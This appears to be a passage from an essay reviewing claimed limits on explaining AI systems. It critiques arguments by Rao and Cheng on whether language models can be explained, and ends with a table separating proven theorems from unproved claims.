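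Most possible functions have no short description. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant, there are about a million possible applicants and 2^1,048,576 ways to decide who gets a loan. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these decision rules have a description of 1,000 bits or less, so a rule picked at random would almost certainly have no short, exact explanation. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and a network that does well on new cases has usually learned some regularity in the data.

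An explanation can also be exactly right about the cases that matter to one person. A rejected applicant may want to know only what would happen if her debts were a little lower, so the explanation doesn't have to cover people with ten times her income. Rao shows that the best short explanation near one input is never worse than the best one for all inputs. He also argues that the length needed grows only slowly as the region around the input gets larger. His proof works if the region is so small that the output hardly changes, because a single number then describes the output throughout the region. For larger regions, he doesn't show how a short program could supply the right number for each part.

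Rao's definition of an explanation also has a problem. The statement "Your score is 54" is short and accurate for anyone almost identical to the applicant, but it doesn't tell her why she got that score.

A short description isn't necessarily understandable either. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, needed only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) observes that both are simple to describe, although the resulting network is large. If the random numbers used in training also come from a simple program, the instructions for rerunning the training are a short description of the whole network. That description reproduces every move exactly, but a chess player couldn't learn from it why the network sacrificed a knight. The telephone directory is the opposite case, because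 its description is very long but a child can understand how to use it. The theorem therefore limits how much we can shorten an exact description, not how well people can understand a system.

### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the boldest claim of all. It concerns *expert systems*, programs popular in the 1980s whose developers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if–then rules. The argument runs as follows:

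1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would work as an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't describe everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture.

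The weak point is the fourth step. The rules people wrote by hand were weaker than language models, but this does not show that every possible set of rules is. A language model is itself a computer program, so it can be described exactly by a set of rules, each a simple operation such as multiplication or addition. People can read any one of these rules but cannot follow billions of them. If "readable" means that people can read each rule, the fourth step is false for this set. If it means that people can take in the whole set, the argument shows at most that a complete description would be too long for them, which few people doubt.

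Rules can also come from a trained network instead of interviews. VIPER extracted a decision tree from a network that played Atari Pong, and the tree played as well as the network. Pong is much easier than conversation, but the result shows that a learned ability can sometimes be expressed as rules.

Cheng then infers that people can't explain what they can't write as rules. This inference depends on the definition in his second step, but an explanation doesn't normally have to reproduce everything a system does. Physicists can explain why heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure without describing the path of each molecule. Gao and colleagues predicted their model's mistakes on nested brackets, although they had no rules for most of what it did. Cheng accepts that such partial explanations are valuable, especially for finding dangerous blind spots. His argument therefore supports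 only the narrower conclusion that people probably can't explain everything about a language model at once.

Even if no set of rules covers the whole model, the valuable part need not be whatever the rules leave out. Adding long numbers is a valuable ability, and a few rules describe it completely. Some behaviour is hard to put into rules and has no value, such as an image network mistaking a slightly altered photo of a panda for a gibbon.

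Cheng argues that rules fail for a deeper reason, which is that language and logic are made of separate symbols and so can't capture variables that change continuously and affect one another. The example is the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox perfectly but can't put his skill into words. The best angle for his knife depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and many other things, which all depend on one another. Lorenz's equations are a counterexample to Cheng's argument, because they describe three continuously changing, interacting variables in three lines. Continuous interaction alone therefore doesn't make a skill impossible to write down, though Cook Ding's may be too complicated.

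Cheng also argues that AI can't do the explaining. He says a model can't explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, and a program can be written to print its own complete code. Cheng adds that if a larger model explained a smaller one, we would need another model to explain the larger one. But people can test an explanation on new cases without knowing how the larger model produced it, so they wouldn't need another model.

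The history of expert systems is still good evidence that people can't write down by hand most of what networks learn about language and images. Cheng also sensibly advises making safety depend on limits to what a system can do, such as restricted permissions, and not only on training it to behave well. But that advice would be just as good if we could fully explain language models.

### Which results are theorems

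| Claim | Status | What is in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A prior of 0 or 1 never changes | Theorem | Absolute certainty about a statement and learning about it |
| Floridi's C × S ≤ k | Conjecture, disproved as published | Guaranteed correctness and breadth |
| No procedure can certify every program's unlimited future | Theorem | Formal guarantees and a method that works for all systems |
| Panigrahy and Sharan's result | Theorem | Trusted freedom from error and solving everything people can |
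| The complexity gap | Theorem | A short explanation and exact agreement on every input |
| Rao's claim about regulation | Unproved | Capability, interpretable explanations and negligible error |
| Cheng's claim about language models | Unproved; the argument has gaps | Explainability and ability |

None of the four theorems is about the conflict between explainability and predictive power, although people call that conflict unavoidable more often than any other. Evidence for it has to come from measurements on particular tasks, and a better method could change those results.
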